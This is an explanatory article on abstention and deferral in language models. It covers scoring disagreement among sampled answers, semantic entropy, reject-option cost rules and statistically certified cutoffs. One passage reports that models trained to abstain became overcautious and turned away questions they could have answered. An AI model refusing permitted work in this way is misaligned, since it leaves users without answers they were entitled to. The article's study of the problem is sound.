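# Abstention and deferral in language models based on disagreement among sampled answers

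## When a language model should hand a question to a person

Language models often give different answers when asked the same question several times. Researchers treat that disagreement as a warning sign. If the answers vary, the system can withhold them or pass the question to a person. In one example from *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 ten separate times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", telling it to give a number only if it knew the answer. Every reply was either 2 or 3, although the word has only one D.

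When the sampled answers disagree, a product built on such a model can show the user the more frequent answer, show nothing, or send the question to a person. In this case the more frequent answer would be wrong, because both answers are. A person could settle this question in a second, but would soon fall behind if thousands arrived in an hour. The decision is hard because disagreement is an unreliable sign of error. Samples can disagree even when the most frequent answer is correct, and they can all agree on a wrong one, as they would have here if all ten replies had been "2".

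### Where the differences come from

A language model generates an answer one word (or piece of a word) at a time rather than looking it up. It computes a probability for every word that could come next, given the text so far. The program then picks one, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Each pick changes the probabilities of the words after it, so two runs on the same question can differ from the first word and end with different answers.

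A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Suppose a model assigns "2" a probability of 0.6 and "3" a probability of 0.4. At temperature 1, the program draws with those probabilities. At temperature 0.5, it squares both numbers and rescales them to sum to one, which gives 0.69 and 0.31. At temperature 2, it takes square roots before rescaling, which brings the probabilities closer together, at 0.55 and 0.45. At temperature 0, it always takes the most likely word, so it prints "2" every time. A low temperature can therefore hide disagreement among the sampled answers without making the model more accurate.

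Using disagreement requires sampling several answers to the same question. In *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023) sampled ten answers per question at a temperature of 0.5, removed capitalization and punctuation, and counted how many matched the answer given at temperature zero. A similar measure is the majority share, the fraction of sampled answers that give the most common answer. If seven of ten answers are "2", the majority share is 0.7.

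### Abstaining and deferring

Abstention means the system gives no answer. Deferral means it abstains and then passes the question to someone else, normally a person. If a help desk system receives 100 questions, answers 70, and forwards 20 of the rest to a clerk, it has abstained on 30 questions and deferred 20 of them.

*Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, defines abstention as refusal to answer but treats it as a spectrum, with replies such as "I can't answer, but I suppose..." somewhere in the middle. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a collection of tests for abstention, uses a second language model to judge whether each reply is an abstention. A reply counts if it expresses ignorance or serious doubt, or points out a problem with the question. A direct answer to the question as written, without enough caveats, does not count.

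Wen and colleagues also give three grounds for abstaining. The question may be unanswerable, the model may have too little confidence in its reply, or the question or reply may conflict with human values (a request for help with something dangerous, for example). They score each ground between 0 and 1, and the system abstains fully if any score is 0. Answer spread, which is how much the sampled answers differ in meaning, bears mainly on confidence, so it does not help with a harmful request that the model answers the same way every time.

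Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Most of them award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so developers who tune a model for such tests are tuning it to guess. But training a model to abstain can make it too cautious. Wen and colleagues cite several experiments in which models trained this way began to turn away questions they could have answered.

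### Answering only above a cutoff

The alternative is to leave the model unchanged and add a rule for when to hand a question to a person. The idea predates language models. Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters from a noisy signal and allowed them to reject a character, which engineers came to call the reject option. He gave weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, restate Chow's rule, in which the relative losses from error and rejection determine when the machine should reject.

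Costs can be hard to name. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, ask the reader to imagine pricing the moment when an autopilot hands a car back to its driver. They work instead with two quantities that anyone can count. Coverage is the fraction of questions the system answers itself, and selective risk is the error rate among those. In their notation $g(x)$ is 1 if the system answers question $x$ and 0 if it abstains, and $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one:

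$$\text{coverage} = E[g(x)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{E[\ell \cdot g(x)]}{E[g(x)]}$$

Selective prediction means answering only the questions whose confidence score reaches a cutoff. In the invented example below, the score is the share of ten sampled answers that match the most common one. Each row shows the result of setting the cutoff at that row's score, so that the system answers that question and all those above it.

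| Question | Majority share | Most common answer | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | right | 20% | 0% (0 of 1) |
| B | 0.9 | right | 40% | 0% (0 of 2) |
| C | 0.8 | wrong | 60% | 33% (1 of 3) |
| D | 0.6 | right | 80% | 25% (1 of 4) |
| E | 0.4 | wrong | 100% | 40% (2 of 5) |

With a cutoff of 0.9, the system answers two questions, gets both right and leaves three for a person. With a cutoff of 0.4, it answers all five and gets two wrong. However, raising the cutoff from 0.6 to 0.8 loses a right answer (question D) and keeps a wrong one (question C), so the selective risk rises from 25% to 33%. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) notes more generally that rejecting more questions usually lowers the selective risk, but not always.

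With a good confidence score and enough data, the tradeoff between the error rate and the share of questions the model answers is smoother. Geifman and El-Yaniv applied confidence cutoffs to a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. When the network accepted 96% of the test images, it misclassified 4.9% of the accepted images, and when it accepted 79%, its error rate fell to 0.9%.

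We can also use the table to measure how good the score is without choosing a cutoff. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The table has three right answers and two wrong ones, which makes six pairs. The right answer has the higher score in five of them (all but D against C), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An uninformative score would have an AUROC of 0.5.

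Calibration is a different property from AUROC. A score is well calibrated if it matches how often answers are right, so that about 70% of answers with a score of 0.7 are right. The shares in the table average 0.74, while only 60% of the answers are right. Five questions are too few to draw a conclusion, but the same gap over thousands of questions would mean that the majority share overstates the model's accuracy. Halving every share would make the calibration worse but leave the AUROC at 0.83, because the order of the questions would not change. The order is enough to apply a cutoff, but calibration matters if someone wants to read the cutoff as a probability, for instance to promise that every answer shown has at least an 80% chance of being right.

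### Three reasons for differing answers

Sampled answers can differ for at least three reasons, and a person is more useful in some of these cases than in others. The discussion above treats disagreement only as a sign of likely error.

The model may lack the fact. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, though he was born in the autumn. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model whose training text rarely or never included the date can only produce a plausible one. Their analysis implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, we can expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong immediately after that training. Researchers call this kind of uncertainty epistemic, meaning that more information can reduce it. A search engine or a person who knows the answer might settle the question.

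The question may have several readings. Cole and colleagues use the example "Where does the new fallout game take place?", about a series of video games. If the questioner means *Fallout 76*, the answer is Appalachia, and a model that takes the question to be about an earlier game will name another place. The authors write the probability of an answer $a$ to a question $q$ as a sum over the possible meanings $d$:

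$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_d P(a \mid d)\,P(d \mid q)$$

Suppose a question could refer to either of two video games, and a model gives both readings equal weight and knows the right answer to each. Its samples will split about evenly between the two answers. An expert on video games could not help much, so the model should ask the user which game they meant. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (2024) studies this problem with tests on ambiguous questions that can have several adequate answers.

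People may also disagree with each other. Six out of ten readers might say that a website comment is insulting and four that it isn't, without anyone having misread it. Such differences in the labels people give to one item are called human label variation, and the label most of them choose is the human majority label. The uncertainty here is aleatoric, which means that it belongs to the item. Collecting more labels measures the split more precisely but doesn't remove it. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes the same difficulty for classifiers in general. Where examples of two classes overlap, more training data does not produce a more accurate model. Deferring the comment to one moderator adds only one more vote, so it may make more sense to ask several people, report the split, or apply a written policy on who decides.

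The spread of answers can't show by itself which of these is going on. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) describes two ways it can mislead about ambiguity. Different readings can lead to the same answer, which hides the ambiguity. For example, "Which country does the new Fallout game take place in?" could refer to either of two games, but both are set in the United States. Answers can also vary when a question has only one sensible reading, because the model lacks the knowledge, and the question then looks more ambiguous than it is. Cole and colleagues ran into a related problem when they tried to predict which questions human raters had marked as ambiguous. Their best method was right 58% of the time on a set where 53% of the questions were marked ambiguous, so calling every question ambiguous would have done almost as well. They worked mainly with PaLM, a 2022 Google model that later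 systems have long overtaken, so the figure is historical. They also suggest that the result may be weak because all questions are somewhat ambiguous, which would not depend on the model's age.

### Taking the person into account

A fixed cutoff hands a question to a person whenever the system's own score is low, regardless of how well that person would do. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, thought this was a mistake and proposed "learning to defer", in which the system also estimates how well the person would do. Their example is a program that screens for melanoma and does badly on the unpigmented kind. A fixed cutoff would pass those cases to the doctor, but if the doctor does even worse on them, the patient is better off with the program's uncertain answer. The same reasoning can favour deferral even when the program is fairly confident. If it has a 90% chance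 of being right and the doctor has a 97% chance, the doctor should decide.

Madras and colleagues prove that the older approach is a special case of theirs. If the person does equally well on every question, their expected error is constant and acts like a fixed penalty for each rejection. A plain cutoff is therefore reasonable when the people answering are about equally reliable across the questions it sends them, but doubtful when their skill varies or their decisions are biased against some group.

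Deciding when to defer also requires estimating the probability that the expert is right. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, give the ideal rule, which is to defer when that probability is at least as high as the probability of the model's best answer. They simulated an expert who was right 75% of the time on half of the image classes and 20% on the rest, and found that an established method estimated the expert's probability of being right as above one on 39.4% of the test images. This happens because the method's formula divides the weight on deferral by one minus that weight, so the result exceeds one whenever the weight is above one half. Their replacement method produces estimates that cannot exceed one, and it cut the average calibration error from 7.6% (with the impossible values rounded down to one) to 3.0%.

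Both papers assume that every case has a true label that can be used to grade both the person and the model. That assumption is reasonable for melanoma, but much less clearly so for a comment that six in ten readers find insulting. If the majority label is treated as the truth, a randomly chosen reader is "right" 60% of the time, while a model that reliably reproduces the majority label is always "right". The rule would then never defer such a comment to a single reader, however closely the readers were split.

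## Measuring the spread of sampled answers

For each question, a system that defers based on answer spread draws N answers from the model, often about ten. If the answers are short, it extracts the part to compare, such as a number or the letter of a multiple-choice option. If they are free text, it groups those that mean the same thing. It then computes a score from the group sizes and compares the score with a cutoff to decide whether to answer or defer.

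The answer the user sees doesn't have to be one of the N samples. Some systems show the most common sample, but Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, drew ten answers at temperature 1 to measure the spread and one more at temperature 0.1 as the model's best answer. When the best answer is drawn separately, the ten samples can in principle agree with each other and still contradict it.

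### Scoring a split

Suppose ten answers to one question fall into groups of six, three and one. Let $k$ be the number of groups and $p_i$ the fraction of answers in group $i$, so that the fractions are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Four simple scores are:

$$\text{majority share} = \max_i p_i = 0.6$$

$$\text{distinct answers} = k = 3$$

$$\text{pairwise disagreement} = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2 = 1 - (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 0.54$$

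$$\text{entropy} = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90$$

Pairwise disagreement is the chance that two answers drawn at random from the ten, with replacement, differ, which here is 0.54. Some programs compare only the 45 pairs of separate samples, of which 27 disagree, giving 0.60. The pairwise approach also works when answers match only in part. In *HalluScan* (2026), Cherif breaks each of five responses into claims and, for each pair of responses, divides the number of shared claims by the number of distinct claims in the two combined.

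Entropy is the average surprise at learning which group an answer belongs to, where the surprise at an outcome of probability $p$ is $-\ln p$. It is zero when all $N$ answers agree and reaches its maximum, $\ln N$, when all $N$ differ (2.30 for ten samples). Natural logarithms give entropy in nats, but some papers use base 2, which gives bits (0.90 nats is 1.30 bits), so a cutoff taken from another paper may need converting.

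The table shows the four scores for several ways in which ten answers can split.

| Split of ten answers | Majority share | Distinct answers | Pairwise disagreement | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 9–1 | 0.9 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| 6–4 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| 5–5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 6–3–1 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| 6–1–1–1–1 | 0.6 | 5 | 0.60 | 1.23 |

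The scores can rank questions differently. A rule based on majority share would defer the 5–5 split before the 6–3–1 split, while a rule based on entropy would do the opposite. Entropy is also much higher for 6–1–1–1–1 than for 6–4, although the leading answer is ahead by five votes in the first split and only two in the second. The most common answer isn't obviously less likely to be right in the more scattered split.

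### Two forerunners

Repeated sampling can also improve the answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) prompted a model to reason step by step, sampled several lines of reasoning, and kept the most common final answer, a method they called self-consistency. The vote also gives the share of samples that agree with the chosen answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites a gain in accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4% on a set of school maths problems, using 40 samples from PaLM-540B, a Google model from 2022. It puts the point of diminishing returns at about 40 samples.

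Voting can succeed even when most of the samples are wrong. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and spreads the rest over seven wrong answers at 10% each, the right answer will usually win. But if one wrong answer has a probability of 40%, drawing more samples makes that answer more likely to win.

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) applied repeated sampling to detecting errors in longer texts. The method compares a passage with others that the same model writes in response to the same request, on the theory that invented details will vary between them. It needs no reference works or access to the model's internal probabilities. Manakul and colleagues tested it on 238 GPT-3 passages, mostly about people, with human labels for each sentence. Their best variant prompts a language model to do the comparison, which they describe as computationally heavy. They also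 note that a sentence can contain both a true claim and a false one, so a single label per sentence is crude.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Counting answers works as long as those with the same meaning are worded the same way. With free text, "Paris" and "It's Paris" would count as a disagreement. To avoid this, *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy, which is computed over groups of answers with the same meaning. In the paper's example, a model gives "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy of the three strings is 0.94, and it falls to 0.33 when the first two are merged into a group with probability 0.9.

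The method treats two answers as having the same meaning if each implies the other, a test called two-way entailment. The first answer starts a group. The method compares each later answer with one member of each existing group and adds it to a group if the two answers pass the test. An answer that matches no group starts a new one. The method attaches the question to both answers before comparing them, because an answer like "Paris" makes a claim only when read with its question, such as "What is the capital of France?"

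A second language model judges whether one answer implies another. Kuhn and colleagues used a small one, DeBERTa-large, and checked its groupings against 300 hand-labelled answers. It was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% on CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage. A later paper by Farquhar and colleagues, which shares three authors with the first, used GPT-3.5 instead because its judgements agreed well with those of human raters. Grouping ten answers takes at most 45 comparisons, and usually far fewer, because the program compares each new answer with only one member of each group.

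A grouping error changes the score even if the model's answers stay the same. In the 6–3–1 example, if the judge wrongly puts two of the six matching answers in a separate group, the split becomes 4–3–2–1, the majority share drops from 0.6 to 0.4, and the entropy rises from 0.90 to 1.28. If the judge merges the group of three with the group of six, the split becomes 9–1, with a majority share of 0.9 and an entropy of 0.33. Either error could move the question's score across a cutoff.

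In a real case of the first kind, Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Of the three sampled answers they print, two give 1 October 1998 and the other gives just 1998. The exact date implies the year but not the reverse, so the two-way test put them in separate groups. Over those three answers alone, the entropy is 0.64 rather than zero. Whether the separation is a mistake depends on the question, since it would be correct if a lawyer needed to know the exact day.

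There are two versions of semantic entropy. The count-based version, which many papers call discrete semantic entropy, uses the fraction of samples in each group, as in the worked example above. The likelihood-weighted version uses the probabilities that the model assigns to the sampled wordings $s$ of an answer to question $x$:

$$P(C_i) = \frac{\sum_{s \in C_i} P(s \mid x)}{\sum_{s} P(s \mid x)}$$

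Suppose a model produces three differently worded answers. Two mean "Paris" and have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and one means "Rome" and has a probability of 0.1. If we count the answers, "Paris" has a share of 2/3 and the entropy is 0.64. If we weight them by probability, "Paris" has a share of 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, and the entropy is 0.50.

The weighted version uses more information, but it tends to give longer answers less weight because the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words. If every word has a probability of 0.8, a two-word answer gets 0.64 and a twelve-word answer with the same meaning gets 0.07. Farquhar and colleagues therefore average the logarithms of the word probabilities instead of adding them, which gives both answers 0.8, though they concede that this step has little theoretical justification. The weighted version also requires the word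 probabilities, which some commercial providers do not offer. The count-based version may be an adequate substitute, since they found that it performed similarly.

For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues break the text into claims. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people, extracted 150 factual claims, and had a language model write questions that each claim could answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times. The researchers computed the entropy over those three answers and the original claim, and averaged it over the questions about that claim. Regenerating each sentence instead would not have worked, because one version might describe the person's family and the next their profession, and the two would look like a contradiction.

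### How much ten samples can reveal

Ten samples give only a rough estimate of how a model would answer over thousands of runs. If the model gives an answer with a true probability of 0.6, the standard error of its share among ten samples is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{10}} \approx 0.15$$

If a model gives a particular answer with probability 0.6, that answer will appear at least eight times in ten samples, and so pass a cutoff of 0.8, in about 17% of runs. Drawing forty samples would halve the standard error but take four times as much compute.

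The majority share also tends to be too high, because it is always computed from the largest group. A model that chooses between two answers with equal probability has a true majority share of 0.5, but over ten samples the measured share averages 0.62.

Entropy errs toward overconfidence as well. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found that the count-based version underestimates semantic entropy at the usual sample sizes, because some meanings that the model could produce never turn up in the samples. Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate the diversity of a forest from a small catch of insects, and the researchers borrowed two of their tools. The Good–Turing rule estimates the probability of the unseen groups as the fraction of samples that form a group of one. In the 6–3–1 split there is one such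 sample, so the rule assigns 10% to unseen meanings and leaves a coverage $\hat{C}$ of 0.9 for the groups in the sample. (This is a different quantity from the coverage of a system that defers.) The Chao–Shen formula then shrinks each share by that factor and gives more weight to rare groups, which a small sample is likely to miss:

$$\hat{H} = -\sum_i \frac{\hat{C}p_i \ln(\hat{C}p_i)}{1 - (1 - \hat{C}p_i)^N}$$

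For the 6–3–1 split, the corrected entropy is about 1.06 instead of 0.90. The formula fails if all ten answers differ, because the Good–Turing rule then assigns all the probability to unseen meanings. McCabe and colleagues avoid this with a second estimate of the number of meanings, derived from graded entailment scores between the answers.

They tested the corrections on five open models with between 3.8 and 12 billion parameters, using the likelihood-weighted entropy of 100 samples as a stand-in for the true value. On biomedical questions, the mean squared error of the plain count-based score from ten samples was between 1.64 and 2.04, depending on the model. Their correction reduced it to between 0.69 and 0.83. The correction had little room to help on questions where the plain score was already close. For Gemma-3 on the general-knowledge questions in HotpotQA, the error fell from 0.09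 to 0.06.

McCabe and Huang (2026) point out in *SENECA* that no entropy estimator is unbiased in general. Their method starts with a guess at the total probability of the unseen groups and scales down the observed shares to make room for it. It then calculates how much probability a sample of that size would miss on average if those shares were true, and adjusts the guess until the two figures match. In simulations with ten samples from 72 distributions, the method had the lowest average error whenever there were more possible groups than samples.

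The bias is larger for questions with many possible meanings, so it can change the order in which questions are ranked. The maximum entropy also rises with the number of samples, from 1.61 nats for five to 2.30 for ten, so developers should not apply a cutoff chosen with ten samples to scores from five.

A small N also limits the number of useful cutoffs. The majority share of ten samples can take only ten values, so a cutoff of 0.75 has exactly the same effect as one of 0.8. Five samples can split in seven ways, with these entropies:

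| Split of five answers | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 4–1 | 0.50 |
| 3–2 | 0.67 |
| 3–1–1 | 0.95 |
| 2–2–1 | 1.05 |
| 2–1–1–1 | 1.33 |
| 1–1–1–1–1 | 1.61 |

### A test with five short answers

In *When Models Hesitate*, a paper from the Association for Computational Linguistics' 2026 student workshop, Arana, Carandang and colleagues tried a version of the procedure for short answers. Their score, "answer instability", is the entropy of the extracted answers. Apart from simple rules, such as treating 26 and 26.00 as equal, it doesn't take into account whether answers mean the same thing. They used 130 prompts: 50 school maths problems, 50 multiple-choice questions and 30 instructions, such as writing a sentence about the weather without any digits. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5) answered each prompt five times at a temperature of 0.7, giving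 520 prompt-model pairs.

In 421 of the pairs, all five answers agreed, and the shared answer was wrong in 40 of them (9.5%). In the other 99, the most common answer was wrong 61 times (61.6%). Any disagreement was therefore a strong sign of error, but the score could not flag the 40 cases in which a model repeated the same mistake five times.

Coverage and accuracy stayed at 81.0% and 90.5% for every cutoff up to 0.5, which the paper presents as evidence that the policy works "without careful threshold tuning". But the results probably stayed the same because all those cutoffs apply the same rule, which is to answer only when all five samples agree. As the table above shows, a 4–1 split has an entropy of just over 0.50, so no split of five answers has a score between zero and 0.5. At 0.6, the rule also accepts 4–1 splits, which raised coverage to 94.2% and lowered accuracy to 84.2%. By subtraction,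 roughly half of the answers with a 4–1 split were wrong. A developer therefore still has to choose between coverage and accuracy, but with five samples, only a few cutoffs produce different rules.

The same paper's comparison with semantic entropy is also weaker than it looks. Arana and colleagues report that their score is competitive with semantic entropy, but for these tasks they grouped answers by exact match rather than by entailment, which they acknowledge makes the two measures functionally equivalent. The test usefully shows that short answers don't need a second model to group them, but it can't show that the simple score would remain competitive on free text.

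The AUROC also varied by task, from 0.963 for the instructions to 0.680 for the maths problems and 0.656 for the multiple-choice questions. For the instructions, the program recorded only whether each reply obeyed the rule, so the five "answers" were five verdicts on correctness. A system that can check the rule directly does not need to infer errors from disagreement, so the two lower figures are the better guide to ordinary questions.

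Deferral is only one response to a high score. Arana and colleagues tried asking the model again, with an instruction to reason step by step. Doing this only for unstable answers raised accuracy from 80.6% to 92.3% and used 22.5% fewer tokens (words or pieces of words) than doing it for every prompt. As they point out, part of the gain may come from the step-by-step instruction rather than from choosing the right prompts. They also report 100% accuracy when every prompt was asked again. That would mean every model got every question right, including the multiple-choice ones, on which the same models had scored between 60% and 82%, which is a reason to be cautious about the results from asking again.

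### Temperature and wording

Kuhn and colleagues found a trade-off in which a higher temperature makes the samples more varied but less accurate. In their tests on TriviaQA with OPT, an open model from 2022, semantic entropy predicted errors best at a temperature of 0.5. They also found that fewer than 20 samples were often enough. Farquhar and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and reported that their results were not particularly sensitive to the details of sampling.

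Larger changes in temperature do matter, and they can make semantic entropy more or less accurate. Park and Cho (2025), in *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, compared temperatures of 1 and 2 with 16 samples per question. For Llama 3 8B, the higher temperature raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.68 to 0.72 on CoQA but lowered it from 0.79 to 0.70 on TriviaQA. On AmbigQA, a set of questions with several readings, the AUROC fell from 0.70 to 0.55, barely better than chance. A change in either the temperature or the number of samples therefore calls for a new cutoff.

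Repeated sampling also does not measure how answers vary with the wording of the prompt. Farquhar and colleagues changed only the random seed between samples, so ten matching answers show that the model is consistent for one phrasing of the question. They suggest rephrasing the question as an extension. Park and Cho propose averaging the score over several paraphrases of the prompt, but leave the experiment to future work.

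### Getting more out of each sample

Many of the samples in an ordinary draw repeat a meaning that the system has already seen. One way to save on computation is to steer the model toward new meanings. Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation*, replace an informative word in a finished answer and let the model continue from there. Park and Cho instead intervene at every word. Their sampler lowers the probability of a next word if it would make the unfinished answer $y$ resemble one of the earlier answers $S$:

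$$\log \tilde{q}(y_t \mid y_{<t}) = \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) - \lambda \max_{s \in S} E(y_{\le t}, s)$$

In this formula, $p$ is the model's own probability for the next word and $E$ measures how strongly the unfinished answer and an earlier one imply each other. A larger $\lambda$ pushes the sampler harder toward new meanings.

Steering distorts the sample by making rare answers appear more often than the model would normally give them. Park and Cho correct for this by weighting each answer by its original probability divided by its probability under the steered sampler. If steering makes an answer twice as likely, that answer counts half as much. The weighting reduces precision. They report that the effective sample size stayed above 40% of the nominal one, so at the lower end, 16 weighted answers give about as much precision as six or seven ordinary ones. However, the weighted answers cover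 more of the meanings that the model can produce.

With 16 samples from Llama 3 8B, the steered sampler raised the AUROC over ordinary sampling from 0.68 to 0.77 on CoQA and from 0.79 to 0.84 on TriviaQA. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the AUROC rose only from 0.88 to 0.89. The method of Aichberger and colleagues was slightly ahead in a few cases, by margins well within the reported variation. A practical drawback of steering is that the system must draw the answers one after another, because each depends on the earlier ones, whereas it can draw ordinary samples in parallel. Steering also needs the model's probabilities at every word, so developers who can see only the finished text cannot use it.

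## Theory: what a cutoff can guarantee

A developer turns a measure of spread into a deferral rule by choosing a cutoff. If the developer knows the probability that each answer is right and how bad an error is compared with a review, they can calculate the best cutoff directly. Developers rarely know that probability, but they can test cutoffs on labelled questions and keep one whose error rate is very likely to be below a target.

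### Weighing errors against reviews

Suppose a wrong answer costs $w$, a review by a person costs $d$, and a right answer costs nothing. Suppose also that the reviewer always gets the answer right. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, giving it costs $(1-p)w$ on average, while deferring costs $d$. Answering is cheaper when

$$(1-p)\,w < d, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > 1 - \frac{d}{w}$$

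Under Chow's rule, a system should defer when the expected cost of answering is higher than the cost of a review. If a wrong answer costs 10 euros and a review costs 1 euro, the cutoff is a 0.9 probability of being right. An answer with a 95% chance of being right costs 50 cents on average, so the system should give it. An answer with an 80% chance costs 2 euros on average, so the system should defer.

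If reviewers are wrong with probability $e$, deferring costs $d + ew$ and the cutoff falls to $1 - e - d/w$. A 5% error rate lowers the cutoff in the example from 0.9 to 0.85.

Chow's rule depends only on which side of the cutoff each probability falls. With a cutoff of 0.8, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, it makes no difference whether the probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96. This weakens the objection in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) that the rule is optimal only if we know the exact probabilities, which is impossible in practice. But an estimate that puts many answers on the wrong side of the cutoff will cost money.

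Using the raw majority share as the probability that an answer is right can let through answers that should go to review, because the share measures how often the model repeats an answer rather than how often the answer is right. In Arana and colleagues' test with five short answers, a 4–1 split has a majority share of 0.8, but only about half of the leading answers in those splits were right. If an error costs 4 euros and a review costs 1, Chow's cutoff is 0.75. A developer who compared the raw share with that cutoff would give those answers without review, at an average cost of about 2 euros each, twice the price of a review.

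The developer can fix this by calibrating the share first. With enough labelled questions, the developer can look up how often answers with a share of 0.8 were right and use that frequency (here about 0.5) in the rule. With fewer labels, developers commonly fit a smooth curve from scores to frequencies. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) does this for stated confidence using Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve. Platt scaling cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy on school science questions from 0.69 to 0.03 for Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model.

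Platt scaling kept the scores in the same order, so, as Shen proves, it left every available combination of coverage and selective risk unchanged.

### Testing one cutoff

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) does not use the probabilities. Its models judge which of two texts is better, and a judgement counts as right if it matches the human majority label. The same procedure works for any task where someone can mark answers right or wrong.

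The developer chooses a target risk $\alpha$ and a failure probability $\delta$. The aim is to find a cutoff whose true selective risk is at most $\alpha$, using a method that succeeds for at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the calibration sets that chance might have produced. For a given cutoff, let $n$ be the number of calibration questions the system would answer and $k$ the number it would get wrong. The upper bound on the risk is the largest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with so few errors:

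$$\hat{R}^{+} = \sup\{R : P(\text{Bin}(n, R) \le k) \ge \delta\}$$

Here $\text{Bin}(n,R)$ is the number of errors in $n$ independent answers, each wrong with probability $R$. The cutoff passes if the bound is at most $\alpha$.

With a 10% risk target at 90% confidence, $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are both 0.1. If the system accepts 100 answers and its true error rate is 10%, it will make five or fewer errors only 5.8% of the time. That is less than $\delta$, so a cutoff with five observed errors passes, and the upper bound on its true error rate is about 9.1%. Six or fewer errors would occur 11.7% of the time, so an observed error rate of 6% is too high to certify the target, and the bound is about 10.3%.

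Some methods use Hoeffding's simpler bound, which adds $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2n}$ to the observed error rate. For five errors in 100 it gives 15.7%, so a cutoff that passes the exact test would fail this one. Dong and Shinnou (2026) compared the two bounds in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, using semantic entropy from ten samples per question. They split each dataset at random into calibration and test halves 100 times. For Qwen2.5-14B on TriviaQA, with a 5% target, there was no acceptable cutoff under the Hoeffding bound in any split, while under the exact bound there was one in every split. With the exact bound, the system answered 62% of the questions with an average error rate of 4.0%.

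### Choosing among several cutoffs

A developer usually wants to try several cutoffs and keep the one with the highest coverage. Each extra test gives a bad cutoff another chance to pass by luck. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the chance of at least one false pass among $m$ independent tests of bad cutoffs as $1-(1-\delta)^m$. With ten tests at $\delta = 0.1$, that is 65%. Real tests overlap because a low cutoff accepts everything that a higher one does. The true chance is therefore smaller, but it can still be well above 10%.

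One solution is to divide $\delta$ by the number of cutoffs, which makes every test harder to pass. Jung and colleagues use fixed-sequence testing instead. They start with the highest cutoff, move down one step at a time until a test fails, and use the last cutoff that passed. In this invented example, the score is the majority share, the calibration set has 200 questions, and the target is again 10% at 90% confidence.

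| Cutoff | Accepted | Wrong | Upper bound | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 60 | 2 | 8.6% | passes |
| 0.9 | 100 | 5 | 9.1% | passes |
| 0.8 | 130 | 9 | 10.7% | fails, testing stops |
| 0.7 | 150 | 9 | 9.3% | never tested |

The developer must use 0.9, even though 0.7 would have passed. Because the procedure stops at the first failure, every test can use the full $\delta$. To select a cutoff whose true risk exceeds the target, the procedure must pass the earliest such cutoff in the list, and the chance of that is at most $\delta$, however many others come later. Jung and colleagues' proof derives the bound for a single cutoff and applies it directly to the selected one, so it needs this argument to be complete.

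The list of cutoffs and its order must be fixed before anyone looks at the calibration labels. This is easy with the majority share because it has so few possible values. In practice, the search can fail if it starts at too high a cutoff. If the first cutoff accepts only five answers, the bound is 37% even with no errors, and the procedure stops without selecting a cutoff. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) allows the search to start from several points in the list, provided that $\delta$ is divided among them.

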